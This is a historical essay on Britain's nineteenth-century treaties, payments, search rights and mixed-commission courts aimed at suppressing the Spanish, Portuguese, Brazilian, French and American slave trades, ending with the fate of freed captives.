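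That August, Wellesley, the ambassador in Madrid, offered a loan of 10 million Spanish dollars (about £2.25 million at the usual rate of four shillings and sixpence to the dollar) for immediate and total abolition. The Spanish government declined in September. In October it offered instead to limit its trade to the area between the equator and 10° north and to end it after eight years. That area included the Gold Coast, the Bights of Benin and Biafra, and Britain's own colony of Sierra Leone. London replied in November that it would accept only total abolition. The same month, Hansard records, ministers had to admit to the Commons that their new treaty with Spain contained no provision for abolishing the trade.

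Britain offered £850,000 in cash on top of the loan, and Spain refused that as well. Castlereagh later called this offer "a millstone about the necks of the British government", because Spanish ministers now knew how much Britain had been ready to spend. He told them that Britain had since exhausted its means in winning the war.

The two governments settled in September 1817. Hansard's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty* gives the terms:

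- Spain banned the trade north of the equator as soon as the two governments exchanged ratifications, with six months for ships already at sea to finish their voyages.
- Spain would abolish the trade everywhere on 30 May 1820, with five months' grace.
- Britain would pay £400,000 in London on 20 February 1818, in one sum, to whomever the king of Spain appointed.

Spanish ships could go on buying captives south of the equator until May 1820. Spain also accepted the searches that Portugal had accepted two months earlier.

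Spain therefore accepted less than half the cash it had earlier refused. Castlereagh gave the Vienna declaration some of the credit, and told the Commons that the Council of the Indies, which advised the king on the colonies, had accepted abolition in principle, with qualifications. The treaty's later deadline probably mattered at least as much. The rejected offer required immediate abolition, whereas the treaty gave Cuban planters more than two and a half years to buy all the people they could.

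### What the payments were worth

Martinez judges that the payments were far smaller than the losses that real abolition would have caused. A rough calculation supports this, although it relies on contemporary estimates. In the Commons debate on the Spanish treaty in February 1818, reported in Hansard, Sir William Burroughs valued a captive at £75 and Joseph Marryat at 350 dollars, or about £79. At £75 each, Spain's £400,000 equalled the price of about 5,300 people. Portugal received £300,000 and the cancellation of at most £600,000 of debt, which together equalled the price of at most 12,000 people.

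Together the two kings received no more than £1.3 million, the price of about 17,300 captives at £75 each. The *Monthly Magazine* estimated the trade at 80,000 captives a year, who would have sold for £6 million at that price. Britain's payments therefore equalled about eleven weeks of sales. Burroughs and Marryat were arguing that Britain owed Spain a great deal, so they may have set the price high, but even at half the price the payments equalled only about five months of sales.

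The traders' profits were much smaller than their sales. If a trader cleared a tenth of the sale price (an illustrative assumption), £1.3 million equalled the profit on about 173,000 captives, or a little over two years of the whole trade. The payments therefore look fairly large beside the merchants' profits, but they went to governments. The merchants, who decided whether the ships sailed, could expect at most some compensation for vessels that Britain had already seized. The payments also did nothing for planters who wanted labour.

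It is also unclear how much of the £400,000 was payment for abolition. The treaty described the sum as compensation for both seized ships and future losses from the ban, without dividing it between the two. Burroughs estimated that Britain had wrongly seized ships carrying 5,000 captives, whom he valued at £375,000, leaving only £25,000 for giving up the trade. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, Henry Brougham guessed that half would go to the shipowners. Castlereagh insisted that the sum went well beyond their claims.

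Supporters of the treaty pointed out that merchants in Havana had offered their king £2 million to let the trade continue, which suggested that Spain was not acting for money alone. Another member, Mr Gordon, doubted that the merchants had £2 million. He added that even if they did, the king might prudently take Britain's £400,000 first and collect from the merchants afterwards, and nobody in the debate answered him.

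### The objection in London

In October 1817 a writer in *The Times* asked, "Why should England pay Spain for performing an act of humanity and justice?" In the Commons the following February, Sir Gilbert Heathcote objected to the payment by pointing to poverty at home. He said the £400,000 would give £50 each to 8,000 people in Britain, and that borrowing it would add £20,000 a year to public spending. Wilberforce replied that the cost was twopence halfpenny a head. That figure is correct only if the cost is spread across an empire of more than 38 million people. Among the 12 million or so in Great Britain, it came to eightpence each, which was still not much.

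Wilberforce gave a better answer when he asked whether Britain did not owe "a sort of smart-money", meaning damages, for the harm it had done through the trade. Charles Grant added that a century earlier Britain had bargained hard for the exclusive right to sell slaves to Spain's colonies, and was now paying Spain to stop buying them. The harm Britain had done is a good reason for it to spend money on abolition, but a weaker reason to give that money to the Spanish king, since the people Britain had wronged were Africans.

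Sir Oswald Mosley objected because he expected Spain to spend the money on its war against its American colonies. He argued that Britain would then free one African by helping to enslave thousands of South Americans. He also warned that if the colonies won their independence, Britain would have to buy abolition again from the new governments. Castlereagh had asked members to keep South America out of the discussion, and he had no real answer, since the treaty put no conditions on how Spain spent the money. The Commons approved the treaty by 56 votes to 4.

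Some of the people with the strongest claims to the money also objected. Several Spanish owners had won rulings in British courts for the return of their ships or their value, but the treaty made them seek payment from their own king instead. Castlereagh defended this partly by arguing that some of these owners were Americans and others posing as Spaniards, whom Madrid was better placed to detect.

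### Total abolition now or a partial ban that could grow

In November 1814 the British government rejected Spain's offer of a partial ban outright, but it then changed its mind. Two months later it paid Portugal for a ban on half the African coast, and in 1817 it paid Spain for a ban that would take nearly three years to become complete.

Castlereagh himself made much of the case against partial bans. As long as Spanish ships could trade lawfully in some places, he told the Commons, the lawful and illegal trades were so mixed that "the one gave ample protection to the other". Under the 1817 treaties, the right to search extended only to captives bought on the forbidden coast, and a Spanish slaver caught north of the equator could escape seizure by proving it had loaded in the south and sailed north to find a fair wind. Sir James Mackintosh, who supported the treaty, thought partial abolition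 produced for a time "perhaps more guilt and misery than existed before". Smugglers treated captives worse, and a known deadline encouraged merchants to buy faster, as Wilberforce had warned in 1814. By accepting the southern trade in a treaty, Britain also gave up any claim that it was already unlawful.

The argument for partial bans was that no better offer was available. Britain had tried and failed to buy immediate abolition from Spain with far more money. Mackintosh valued a partial ban chiefly as a step towards a universal one, and he thought the treaty's most important feature was the right of search, which European states had never before granted each other in peacetime. Castlereagh likewise said that the enforcement articles mattered far more to him than Spain's formal consent to abolition. A government that had accepted inspection on half the coast would find it harder to refuse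 it on the rest.

The offer Britain refused would have ended Spain's trade in October 1822, eight years after October 1814. By waiting, Britain brought the final date forward by about two and a half years, but Spain had no ban on its own trade for three years. Britain probably lost little by this, because the offer would have left the busy ports between the equator and 10° north open for all eight years.

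Portugal's partial ban turned out worse than Spain's. Spain's treaty set a final date, so the ban widened in 1820 without another negotiation. Portugal had promised only to agree on a date later, and Britain had cancelled the loan before a date was set, so it had less to offer when it later asked Portugal to ban the trade south of the equator.

### Brazil pays for recognition

Brazil declared its independence from Portugal in 1822, and Mosley's warning about new governments came partly true. The largest market for captives now belonged to a state that had signed nothing at Vienna. Several of the new Spanish American states had banned the trade, but Brazil did not. Mackintosh had praised the Spanish American states in 1819 for making the ban one of their first acts, even though slaveholders dominated their governments.

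Brazil wanted other governments to recognise its independence, and recognition cost the British treasury nothing. George Canning, who had succeeded Castlereagh as foreign secretary, made abolition a condition. Britain helped get Portugal to accept Brazil's independence in 1825, and in November 1826 Brazil signed a treaty to end its slave trade three years after ratification, in March 1830. Merchants again had several years to import more captives before the ban.

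*Brazil and the slave trade, 1827–1839* (2010) recounts that Robert Gordon, the British minister in Rio, warned Canning within days of obtaining the treaty that it would be "in the highest degree unpopular", and later admitted that Brazil had conceded it "in opposition to the views and wishes of the whole Empire". Gordon had negotiated the treaty himself and had every reason to present it as a success, so his pessimism is good evidence of its unpopularity. Recognition had the same defect as the cash payments, because Britain could grant it only once and could not easily take it back if Brazilian officials let slave ships land.

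### Signatures, compliance and the claim of a debt

In May 1835, fifteen years after Spain's deadline for ending its slave trade, Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the Commons to tell the king that the trade was continuing, chiefly under the Spanish and Portuguese flags, "to an extent almost as great as at any former period". Buxton led the antislavery members and wanted tougher treaties. But the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who defended the current governments in Madrid and Lisbon, did not dispute his account of the trade's size, and the House agreed to the motion, according to Hansard.

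The payments bought signatures and permission to search, but not compliance, and their design gave little reason to expect it. Britain paid fixed sums to the two crowns on fixed dates, and Spain's £400,000 fell due twenty-seven months before the complete ban began. No later instalment depended on how many ships sailed, and Britain could not reclaim anything if the trade went on. Officials in Havana, whose cooperation mattered most, had no stake in the money. Brougham had thought the right of search alone worth the £400,000, and that is the best defence of the bargain, because British officers could use the right whatever Madrid wanted. Mackintosh overstated the case when he said that the treaty "left nothing to the faith of the Spanish government", because British officers could seize only ships with captives already on board, and Spain still appointed half the judges.

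The money gave Britain an argument. Gordon, the member of Parliament who had been sceptical about the Havana merchants, supported the payment in 1818 even though he thought Spain might cheat, because it would "put us in the right" and give Britain the strongest claims afterwards. British diplomats used this argument for decades. When Spain or Portugal enforced a treaty half-heartedly, Martinez writes, the diplomats reminded its ministers that Britain had paid in advance. The 1835 motion described both countries as bound "by the payment of large sums of money, and the remission of debts" to abolish the trade totally.

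This was accurate for Spain, but Portugal had accepted payment only for ending its slave trade north of the equator, so the payments alone could not oblige it to end the trade south of it. Britain's better argument was that the 1815 treaty allowed the southern trade only to supply Portugal's own possessions across the Atlantic. After Brazil became independent, Portugal had no such possessions, so its merchants could not lawfully sell enslaved people there.

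In April 1839 Lord Palmerston, by then foreign secretary, was still citing the payments in a note for the ambassador in Lisbon to deliver. That summer Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent.

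## Obtaining the right to search foreign ships

Traders who ignored a ban on the slave trade could make large profits. Captain Sir James Yeo, a British naval officer who had served off West Africa, reported in 1816 that a captive bought near the mouth of the Lagos River sold in Brazil for more than fourteen times the purchase price. Governments that had banned the trade could not see what a ship was carrying in mid-ocean, and most made little effort to find out.

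France had a ban on the slave trade but refused to let foreign powers inspect its ships. Its royal order of January 1817 forbade ships to bring captives into French colonies, but not to take them out of Africa. So at Gorée and in Senegal, which Britain had recently handed back, French merchants openly collected captives and shipped them elsewhere. Hurst writes that when Castlereagh complained, the French premier, the Duke of Richelieu, investigated and found that his officials there were encouraging the trade. The French legislature closed the loophole in April 1818, and a small French squadron caught several slavers off Senegal. Yet twenty-five slavers flying the French flag appeared off West Africa in the first ten months of 1820, and another eighty-six sailed from the River Bonny alone between November 1820 and July 1821.

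These counts come largely from British officers, who wanted the power to search. Some of the ships were Spanish vessels that had switched to the French flag when Spain's ban took full effect in May 1820. But the traders would not have done so if they had expected French warships to stop them.

### The judgment in *Le Louis*

*Le Louis*, a French ship, left Martinique for Africa in January 1816. On 11 March the *Queen Charlotte*, a British cutter, stopped it some thirty miles from Cape Mesurado, in what is now Liberia. The French crew fought back and, in the Crown's version, reported in the High Court of Admiralty's *Le Louis* (1817), killed eight British sailors and wounded twelve. The French had bargained for twelve captives on shore but had not yet taken them aboard. The vice-admiralty court at Sierra Leone condemned the ship, and the owners appealed to Sir William Scott in London.

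The Crown's lawyers argued that France had already banned the trade, so under the *Amedie* rule the owners had no claim a British court could uphold. They cited the irons, the platforms and the large stock of water and beans as proof of a slaving voyage, and said the owners had come to court with hands stained with blood. Stephen Lushington, for the owners, replied that the captors were to blame for the bloodshed because they had attacked. Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817* recounts his argument that the navy had no more authority off Cape Mesurado than in "the middle of the Baltic Sea".

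Scott accepted that the ship was slaving and that French law forbade it, but he ruled for the owners. He confirmed that in peacetime a warship could search foreign ships only for piracy or with their government's consent by treaty. He reasoned that slave traders were not pirates, because pirates attack anyone they meet and alarm every nation, whereas slave traders did business with particular countries and frightened no others. France had promised to ban the trade but had not permitted searches, and at Vienna the powers had only condemned the trade. Scott repeatedly stressed his dislike of the trade, but he ordered the ship returned and left its crew to French justice.

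Portugal and Spain had already signed search treaties with Britain when Scott ruled in *Le Louis* on 15 December 1817. Only the Dutch treaty followed, although *Securing Europe* presents all three as a response to the ruling. The ruling left Britain with no alternative to treaties, since any captain who seized a French slave ship could now expect a British court to overrule him. In February 1819 a British captain took the French ship *Sylph*, which was carrying more than 380 captives to Guadeloupe. Castlereagh had to return the ship, reprimand the captain and promise compensation. The following year he sent back four more French slave ships, with apologies. Helfman notes that textbooks of international law still cite *Le Louis* for the principle that states may not interfere with each other's shipping on the high seas.

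### How a treaty search worked

The 1817 treaties allowed only warships carrying special instructions to search. These instructions were a written authority from the warship's own government, which later treaties also called a warrant. The warship's officers could stop a merchant ship of the other country if they suspected "upon reasonable grounds" that it had captives aboard. They were to search "in the most mild manner", and to avoid insult the governments required the searching officer to be of suitable rank.

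The 1862 *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* sets out the search procedure most fully. The boarding officer had to be at least a lieutenant, unless he had taken over from a superior who had died or was absent. He showed the merchant captain his special instructions and gave him a signed certificate stating his rank, his ship and that the only purpose of the search was to find out whether the vessel was in the slave trade. If everything was in order, he recorded the search in the ship's log and let the vessel go.

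A naval officer who found captives or slaving equipment on a ship could detain it. He then wrote a declaration recording the ship's condition, latitude and longitude, listed its papers and certified the number of captives. He left the master and a few of the crew aboard, and a small naval party sailed the ship to a court. If an officer detained a ship arbitrarily, his government had to compensate the owner within a year of the judgment. Governments also had to punish officers who wilfully broke the rules. But the owner got no compensation, even if the court released the ship, if it had carried any item on a list of suspicious equipment, such as shackles or an oversized boiler.

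Many of these rules addressed complaints about Britain's wartime searches, in which naval officers had also taken sailors off American vessels to serve in the Royal Navy. An officer who had certified that he was looking only for slaves could not lawfully take sailors.

The right was formally mutual, so Spanish and Dutch naval officers could search British merchant ships on the same terms. But British warships made the vast majority of captures, Martinez writes, because the other governments sent few ships on patrol and sometimes did not patrol even their own colonial waters. Britain therefore gave up little by agreeing to be searched, though the concession was not purely formal, since British subjects were still in the trade. When Castlereagh's ambassador raised the case of the *Sylph* in Paris, the French premier replied curtly that a French warship had just caught a British slaver.

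### One treaty at a time

Britain sought search rights in three ways. It made treaties with one state at a time, it asked the great powers to agree on a common system, and it tried to have slave traders declared pirates, whom any warship could already stop.

Treaties with single states succeeded first because British ministers could offer each government something it wanted. Portugal and Spain received money. According to Hurst, Spain's ministers also hoped that Britain would help reconcile them with their rebellious American colonies, and Britain had told them confidentially that it would not help until they signed an acceptable treaty against the trade. The Dutch had no large slave trade left to protect. Their ministers hinted during three months of talks that they wanted a payment, received none, and signed reluctantly in May 1818.

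The treaties took a long time to have any effect. According to Hansard, Castlereagh told the Commons in February 1819 that the courts for captured ships were still not sitting. The legislature had not yet approved the Dutch treaty. Wilberforce complained that every day's delay was a death warrant for hundreds of people.

The larger weakness was that each treaty covered only one flag. When John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, turned down a British proposal in 1821, he wrote that as long as any one maritime state, "however inconsiderable", refused mutual search, its adoption by all the others would be useless. Adams was excusing his own government's refusal, and he exaggerated, because each new treaty left slavers with fewer flags to choose from. But he was right that slavers would move to the remaining flags, including the American one.

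### Aix-la-Chapelle and Verona

Castlereagh wanted a common system from the start. In May 1816 he told his ambassador in Russia to propose a league of maritime states against both slave traders and the Barbary pirates of North Africa, who enslaved Europeans. The league would in effect have placed everyone's merchant ships under British policing, and it attracted no support. In December 1817 he called a conference of the five great powers in London and proposed a limited right of search. The French ambassador insisted that nothing could happen without Portugal. Castlereagh then invited Portugal, but the talks led nowhere.

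Castlereagh tried again in the autumn of 1818 at Aix-la-Chapelle, where the allied leaders met to end their military occupation of France. Russia, Austria and Prussia refused to let British warships search their merchant vessels. Tsar Alexander instead proposed a neutral international body with a governing council drawn from all civilised states, a court, a headquarters on the African coast and its own warships, with power to search vessels of every flag. He argued that governments could grant the right of search to such a body without arousing national jealousies.

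The Russian plan would have removed the main French grievance, because French captains would not have had to submit to British officers. But Alexander wanted the body to start work only after Portugal had abolished its trade, and Castlereagh objected that this would delay the plan indefinitely. He also argued that a force answering to no government would be irresponsible, and that the United States would oppose it. The objection about timing was sound, since Portugal did not accept a comprehensive treaty until 1842. Hurst thinks Castlereagh's real reason was to protect Britain's command of the sea. An earlier starting date would have met the objection about timing, so Hurst is probably right about at least part of the motive. The Congress sent King John VI of Portugal a letter urging him to end the trade, and he ignored it.

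Castlereagh killed himself in August 1822, shortly before the next congress, at Verona. His successor, George Canning, had the Duke of Wellington ask the powers there to declare slave trading piracy, renew the Vienna declaration and boycott Brazilian produce. Wellington reported that the Austrian, Prussian and Russian delegates smiled at the boycott, since Brazilian sugar reached Europe in British ships that Britain could regulate itself. Alexander promised to support everything but the boycott, then withdrew his promise. When Wellington threatened to put this on the official record, the Russians agreed to endorse the piracy proposal. Metternich also endorsed it for Austria, knowing that France would never allow it. The congress ended by condemning the trade again, in a text the delegates called a resolution because they thought a "declaration" would give the slave trade too much dignity.

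The smiles were justified, because while Wellington was asking other governments to give up Brazilian goods, Canning told Wilberforce that Britain would not give them up even if the others did. He wrote that it would mean giving up the import and re-export of Brazil's sugar and cotton, and that nobody would dare do that without consulting the merchants.

### Why France and the United States refused

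French ministers objected to British searches so soon after France's defeat, though they did not defend the slave trade. At Aix-la-Chapelle, Richelieu pointed out that the allied army was only then leaving France. He argued that if France accepted the searches, its people would think it had done so in return for the evacuation, and would doubt that their country was the equal of its allies. Chateaubriand, who spoke for France at Verona, later wrote that abolition was hard to enforce because it was an article in a treaty won by Wellington's victories. The premier, Villèle, told Wellington that the French regarded every effort to enforce the ban as "a national disgrace".

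A mutual right of search would also be unequal in practice, because Britain had so many more warships at sea than France that British officers would do most of the searching. A wrongly detained French merchant would lose his voyage even if he was compensated later. Chateaubriand added that British planters had had twenty years to prepare for the end of the trade, while foreign planters had had almost none.

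Baron Pasquier, the foreign minister in 1820, made the more practical argument that naval squadrons alone could never stop the trade. He said governments needed to register the slaves in every colony, so that a planter could not pass off a new captive as an old one, and London insurers needed to stop covering slavers under foreign flags. He was largely right about the squadrons, since the last branches of the trade, to Brazil and Cuba, ended only when local authorities acted on land.

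American objections to a right of search went back to the wartime searches that had helped cause the War of 1812. American governments had since insisted that no foreign warship could stop an American vessel in peacetime. President James Monroe called a right of search for an offence that was not piracy "repugnant to the feelings of the nation". He also thought the mixed courts, which had foreign judges and allowed no appeal, were incompatible with the American constitution. Congress was also divided between North and South over slavery, and any treaty about slave ships raised that dispute.

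Both governments were sincere in objecting to foreign officers, but that objection does not explain why they did so little with their own. In April 1822 the Duke de Broglie proposed a bill in the French upper house to enforce French law more strictly. The bill would not have allowed British officers to board any ships, yet after hearing him the peers defeated it by voting to adjourn. Sovereignty was a good reason to refuse British help, but it was also convenient for legislators who did not much want the law to work.

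### Calling slave traders pirates

If slave trading were piracy, warships could stop suspected slavers under the existing law of the sea, and Monroe could agree to searches without granting a new right. Congress had declared slave trading piracy under American law in 1820, making it punishable by death. In 1824 Britain and the United States agreed on a convention under which both would treat slave traders as pirates, each could search the other's ships, and accused traders would be tried only in the courts of their own country.

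The Senate then attached conditions, one of which excluded the American coast from the waters where ships could be searched. Britain rejected them, and the convention lapsed. When Britain and France invited the United States to join their search treaty in 1834, American ministers objected to a clause on searches off the American coast. The two governments offered to drop it, but the United States still declined.

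Even if the Senate had agreed, the convention would have allowed searches only of British and American ships. A state could call its own slave traders pirates, but Scott had held that this did not make them pirates under the law of nations, so a French or Portuguese slaver would have been as safe as before. Declaring slavers pirates was therefore another way of making a treaty with one state at a time, with the advantage that it spared American pride.

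### France grants the right and withdraws it

France gave way after the revolution of July 1830, which brought Louis-Philippe to the throne with a government that wanted British friendship. A convention of 1831 allowed each country to search the other's merchant ships, and a supplementary one in 1833 added details of the procedure. The captor handed a suspected ship over to the courts of the ship's own country, so no foreign judges were involved. Castlereagh had suggested this arrangement to Wellington in August 1814, "[t]o soften the exercise of this power". Martinez finds that very few slavers flew the French flag after 1831.

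In December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty in London giving their warships the right to search one another's merchant ships in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. This was close to what Castlereagh had asked for at Aix-la-Chapelle. But Britain and France had quarrelled over Egypt in 1840, and French public opinion had turned against British searches. Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, protested to the French government that the treaty threatened every nation's sovereignty. The three eastern powers ratified the treaty, but Louis-Philippe refused. In 1845 he ended the searches allowed by the earlier conventions, and France promised instead to keep an agreed number of its own warships off the African coast.

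Slavers did not return to the French flag after 1845. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, told a Commons committee in 1848 that France was enforcing its ban effectively. His evidence supports French ministers' long-standing claim that a state could police its own ships without foreign help, although they had also made that claim in 1820, when French slavers were sailing in large numbers. By 1845 French authorities had also stopped captives from entering the country's Caribbean colonies, so French merchants had much less reason to trade in slaves.

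### The American flag

Although their governments could not agree on searches, American and British naval officers cooperated for a time on the African coast. In March 1840 Commander William Tucker of HMS *Wolverene* and Lieutenant John Paine of the USS *Grampus* agreed that each would detain slavers that the other could lawfully seize, and hand them over. The American government disavowed the agreement in 1841, and its minister in London protested that British boardings were "alarming to national sovereignty". Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, answered that rights which Britain and France had granted each other could hardly be incompatible with any state's honour. This argument no longer held once France withdrew those rights.

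That December the Admiralty ordered its officers not to capture or even visit American ships, "whether they shall have slaves on board or not". Officers could still check the papers of a vessel they suspected of falsely flying the American flag, but had to report every such boarding to London. The distinction between visiting a ship to check its flag and searching it for slaves was hard to apply at sea, since an officer had to board the ship to find out whether its flag was genuine.

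In the Webster-Ashburton Treaty of 1842, the United States promised to station its own squadron off the African coast but did not grant Britain the right to search American ships. Martinez counts 103 slave ships that the American navy captured and brought before American courts between 1837 and 1862, most of them after the treaty. Prosecutors charged more than a hundred people, but few were convicted and only one was executed. For many years American law did not cover ships that were fitted out for slaving but had no captives aboard yet. Slavers therefore sailed to Africa under the American flag to avoid British searches, then switched to another country's flag after loading their captives to avoid capture by the American navy.

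The scale of this practice is uncertain. Most known slaving voyages between 1830 and 1850 were not made under the American flag, but the voyage records may miss ships that used it only on the way out. When Palmerston was asked in 1848 whether American consent was essential, he answered that if Spain and Brazil honestly kept their treaties, the trade would be "practically extinct" even without it.

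### The 1862 treaty and the end of the Cuban trade

The trade to Cuba fell sharply in the late 1840s and grew again in the 1850s. Most of the ships in that decade flew either the American flag or no flag, and many fitted out in New York. The southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861, and their senators left Congress. Abraham Lincoln's government needed British goodwill during the Civil War. Although some slaveholding states stayed in the Union, the government had no slaveholding allies to offend by attacking the Atlantic trade.

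William Seward, the secretary of state, and Lord Lyons, the British minister, signed the treaty in Washington on 7 April 1862. It met most of the old American objections. Officers could search ships only within 200 miles of the African coast and thirty leagues of Cuba, and never in the other country's territorial waters. Condemned crews went home for punishment under their own country's law. But the United States accepted mixed courts, including one in New York, though Monroe had thought such courts unconstitutional.

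By the late 1860s slavers were carrying only a few hundred captives a year across the Atlantic, and in 1867 the Cuban trade was nearly over. Martinez calls the Anglo-American treaty the catalyst. She argues that it removed the last flag that protected slavers from search, and that Cuban officials, who now expected the trade to end, began to enforce Spain's ban. She concludes that American participation was probably sufficient to end the trade. The Anglo-American mixed courts never heard a case, which she takes as a sign that the treaty deterred slavers.

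The timing fits her account, but the treaty was not the only change that spring. On 20 May 1862, five days before the two governments exchanged ratifications, the House of Lords heard that Lincoln had already ordered the suppression of the trade and acted against the fitting-out of slave ships in New York. Prosecutions were under way and, according to Hansard, "one had been hanged". A shipowner who gave up slaving that year may have feared the New York courts more than the British navy, so the empty mixed courts fit either explanation.

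The treaty also did little about searches of ships without a flag, since any warship could already board them, but it made sailing on such ships riskier for American crews. Under its ninth article, a British officer who found Americans on a flagless slaver was to wait until a court had condemned the ship and then send them to the United States for trial, where they could be sentenced to death.

The treaty was probably a large part of why the trade ended so quickly after 1862, but it is unlikely to have ended the trade alone. The Royal Navy had been able to search Spanish ships since the 1810s, yet captives were landed in Cuba for more than forty years afterwards because officials there allowed it. Martinez's own account depends on those officials changing their minds. American consent helped persuade them, and the government that gave it had begun to hang slave traders before the treaty took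 effect.

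## Judging captured ships and closing the gaps in the treaties

When a British officer detained a foreign ship under a treaty, a court had to decide whether the detention was justified. Spain and Portugal had little reason to leave that to British judges, because the court at Sierra Leone had condemned their ships on doubtful grounds during the war. Martinez writes that officials in the colony advised Castlereagh in 1817 that foreigners would object less if the courts of the ship's own country, or a tribunal appointed for the purpose, gave judgment. The treaties of 1817 and 1818 created such tribunals, called mixed commissions, each with judges from Britain and one treaty partner. Governments had appointed joint commissions before, but only to settle old claims, not to judge future captures.

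Each treaty provided for one court on British soil and one on the partner's. From 1819, three courts at Freetown, Sierra Leone, judged Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch ships, and the others sat at Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Surinam. After Brazil's treaty of 1826, an Anglo-Brazilian court replaced the Anglo-Portuguese one at Rio, and another opened at Freetown.

### The *Matilda* at Havana

Early on 4 December 1837, the British brig HMS *Snake* caught up with the Spanish schooner *Matilda* near Cuba. *Maritime Policing and the Pax Britannica* (Beeler, 2006) traces the case through the papers of the *Snake*'s commander, Alexander Milne. The schooner had come from Ambriz in Angola with 259 captives, 158 of them boys, girls and small children. Milne completed the usual declaration and put a prize crew aboard to sail the ship to the Anglo-Spanish court at Havana.

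Every mixed commission followed much the same procedure. The officer in charge of the prize handed over the ship's papers and an affidavit about the capture. A registrar appointed by the local government then asked witnesses from both ships a long list of set questions, including who owned the captured ship, what course it had sailed and whether anyone had destroyed any papers. The two judges worked mainly from the registrar's written summary. Representatives called proctors argued for the captor and the owner. Some of the proctors and some of the judges were not lawyers.

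If the judges agreed, the case was over. If they disagreed, they drew lots to choose between two arbitrators, one from each country, and the chosen arbitrator cast the deciding vote. Neither side could appeal. The treaties allowed twenty days for all this, but courts took from a few days to several months.

The *Matilda* was an easy case, since Spain had banned the trade everywhere in 1820 and the captives were still aboard. By the end of January 1838 the court had condemned the ship. Milne, who before leaving England had looked forward to catching slavers at "£5 a head", was by then writing to his brother about his other prizes.

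After the court condemned a ship, officials auctioned it, and the two governments split the proceeds. Slave traders could buy the ship back at the auction, so in later years officials broke up some vessels and sold the pieces. The court could not punish the crew. It sent a few men home for trial, where courts usually acquitted them, and released most of the others. British commissioners at Sierra Leone complained in 1841 that released sailors helped to man the next slaver.

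The court gave each captive a certificate of freedom, and a clerk recorded the person's name, age, language and identifying marks in a register. Until then the captives often had to wait on the ship that had carried them. The governments at Havana and Rio usually refused to let them ashore, calling them a danger to public order, and Britain eventually moored ships in both harbours to house them. At Freetown the governor often let them land. Even so, captives died between capture and judgment on all ten ships that came before the Anglo-Portuguese court there in the second half of 1838. The deaths ranged from two to thirty-one per ship.

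### Why it mattered where the court sat

Martinez has counted how the cases ended, using the SlaveVoyages database. The percentages follow from her totals.

| Court | Condemned | Released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Loanda, in Portuguese Angola | 5 | 6 | 45% |

About one ship in eighteen escaped condemnation at Freetown, and more than one in three at Rio. The totals are not exact. An older count by the historian Leslie Bethell gives Freetown 528 cases, Havana 50 and Rio 44, but the differences are too small to change the overall pattern. The Loanda figure rests on only eleven cases, but it is unsurprising because the Portuguese judges there in 1844–45 were notorious for taking part in the slave trade.

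Freetown was a British colony, and judges of every nationality died there of tropical diseases. When a British judge died or fell ill, the governor or another colonial official could take his place the same day. Other governments took months or years to send a replacement, and sometimes sent nobody. After some argument, the governments agreed that a court should carry on with whoever was present, so for long periods only British officials sat on the mixed commissions at Freetown.

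The Anglo-Brazilian court there heard 109 cases, and in 81 of them the British judge sat without a Brazilian colleague. The two judges agreed in 18 of the other 28 cases. In the remaining 10, the British judge always voted to condemn the ship and the Brazilian judge to release it. Every arbitrator then sided with his own country's judge, so the draw that chose the arbitrator decided the case. If a Brazilian judge had sat in all 109 cases and disagreed as often as he did in those 28, about 39 ships would have gone to arbitration and about 20 would probably have escaped condemnation.

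Arbitrators elsewhere did not always vote this way. In 1840 a British arbitrator at Rio sided with the Brazilian judge. British commissioners also praised several of their Spanish and Brazilian colleagues, and when Britain complained that Brazil's judge at Sierra Leone was mixing with slave traders, Brazil removed him. The British judges were not independent in the modern sense either. The Foreign Office told them when they had misread a treaty, and in 1837 it reprimanded them for not writing in black ink. The judges agreed in 18 of 28 cases, which suggests that most Brazilian judges would condemn a ship when the evidence and the treaty were clear.

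At Rio and Havana, the foreign seats were easier to fill, but the public was hostile. Beeler, drawing on Bethell, reports that the Rio commissioners of the 1830s often needed the national guard to escort them through crowds that threw stones at the courthouse. A man who had represented British captors there quit in 1839 after death threats. Some of the later Spanish judges at Havana owned large slave plantations.

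Naval officers in American waters sent a few Spanish, Dutch and Brazilian ships across the Atlantic to Freetown. Beeler suggests they may have done so because of local conditions at the courts. Hearings at Freetown were usually faster. The officers had to send Portuguese ships there, because no Anglo-Portuguese court sat in the Americas between Brazil's independence and 1842. Beeler found that between 1828 and 1839 the navy made more than a quarter of its captures in the Caribbean and off South America, about twice the share that the location of the courts would suggest. One of them was the *Arrogante*, a Portuguese ship that Milne stopped off western Cuba eleven days before the *Matilda*. It had 406 captives aboard, and only 330 were alive when the prize crew reached Jamaica. The ship and its captain then had to cross the ocean again so that a court in Africa could condemn it.

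### What freedom meant for the people released

The courts at Sierra Leone freed about 65,000 people between 1819 and 1846. The Havana courts freed about 10,000 and the Rio courts about 3,000. The treaties required the local government to apprentice these people, usually to an employer for a fixed term. But the treaties did not make the freed people subjects or citizens of any state, or give anyone the job of checking how employers treated them.

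At Sierra Leone, most of the freed Africans became labourers once their apprenticeships ended, and a few worked for the courts as clerks and messengers. Martinez judges that they fared about as well as the colony's other free Africans and benefited from their freedom as long as they stayed near British territory. Few returned to their families, according to Boston Review. Some who left the colony to trade or farm fell into the hands of slave dealers again.

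In December 1844 Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp swore before the police magistrate at Freetown that they had been enslaved again after a court had freed them and they had served apprenticeships. Kidnappers and local rulers had seized them, and a Spanish dealer south of the colony had bought them, ignored their protests that they were British subjects, and put them on the *Engañador* with 345 others. A British ship captured the *Engañador* early in its voyage, and the Anglo-Spanish court at Freetown freed the three men a second time.

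The people freed at Havana and Rio, known as *emancipados*, were much worse off. The Brazilian government hired them out and kept many for its own use. Officials at first said they were well treated, but complaints eventually forced an inquiry. In both places employers repeatedly extended the apprenticeships. Palmerston told a Commons committee in 1848 that the *emancipados* were "virtually slaves".

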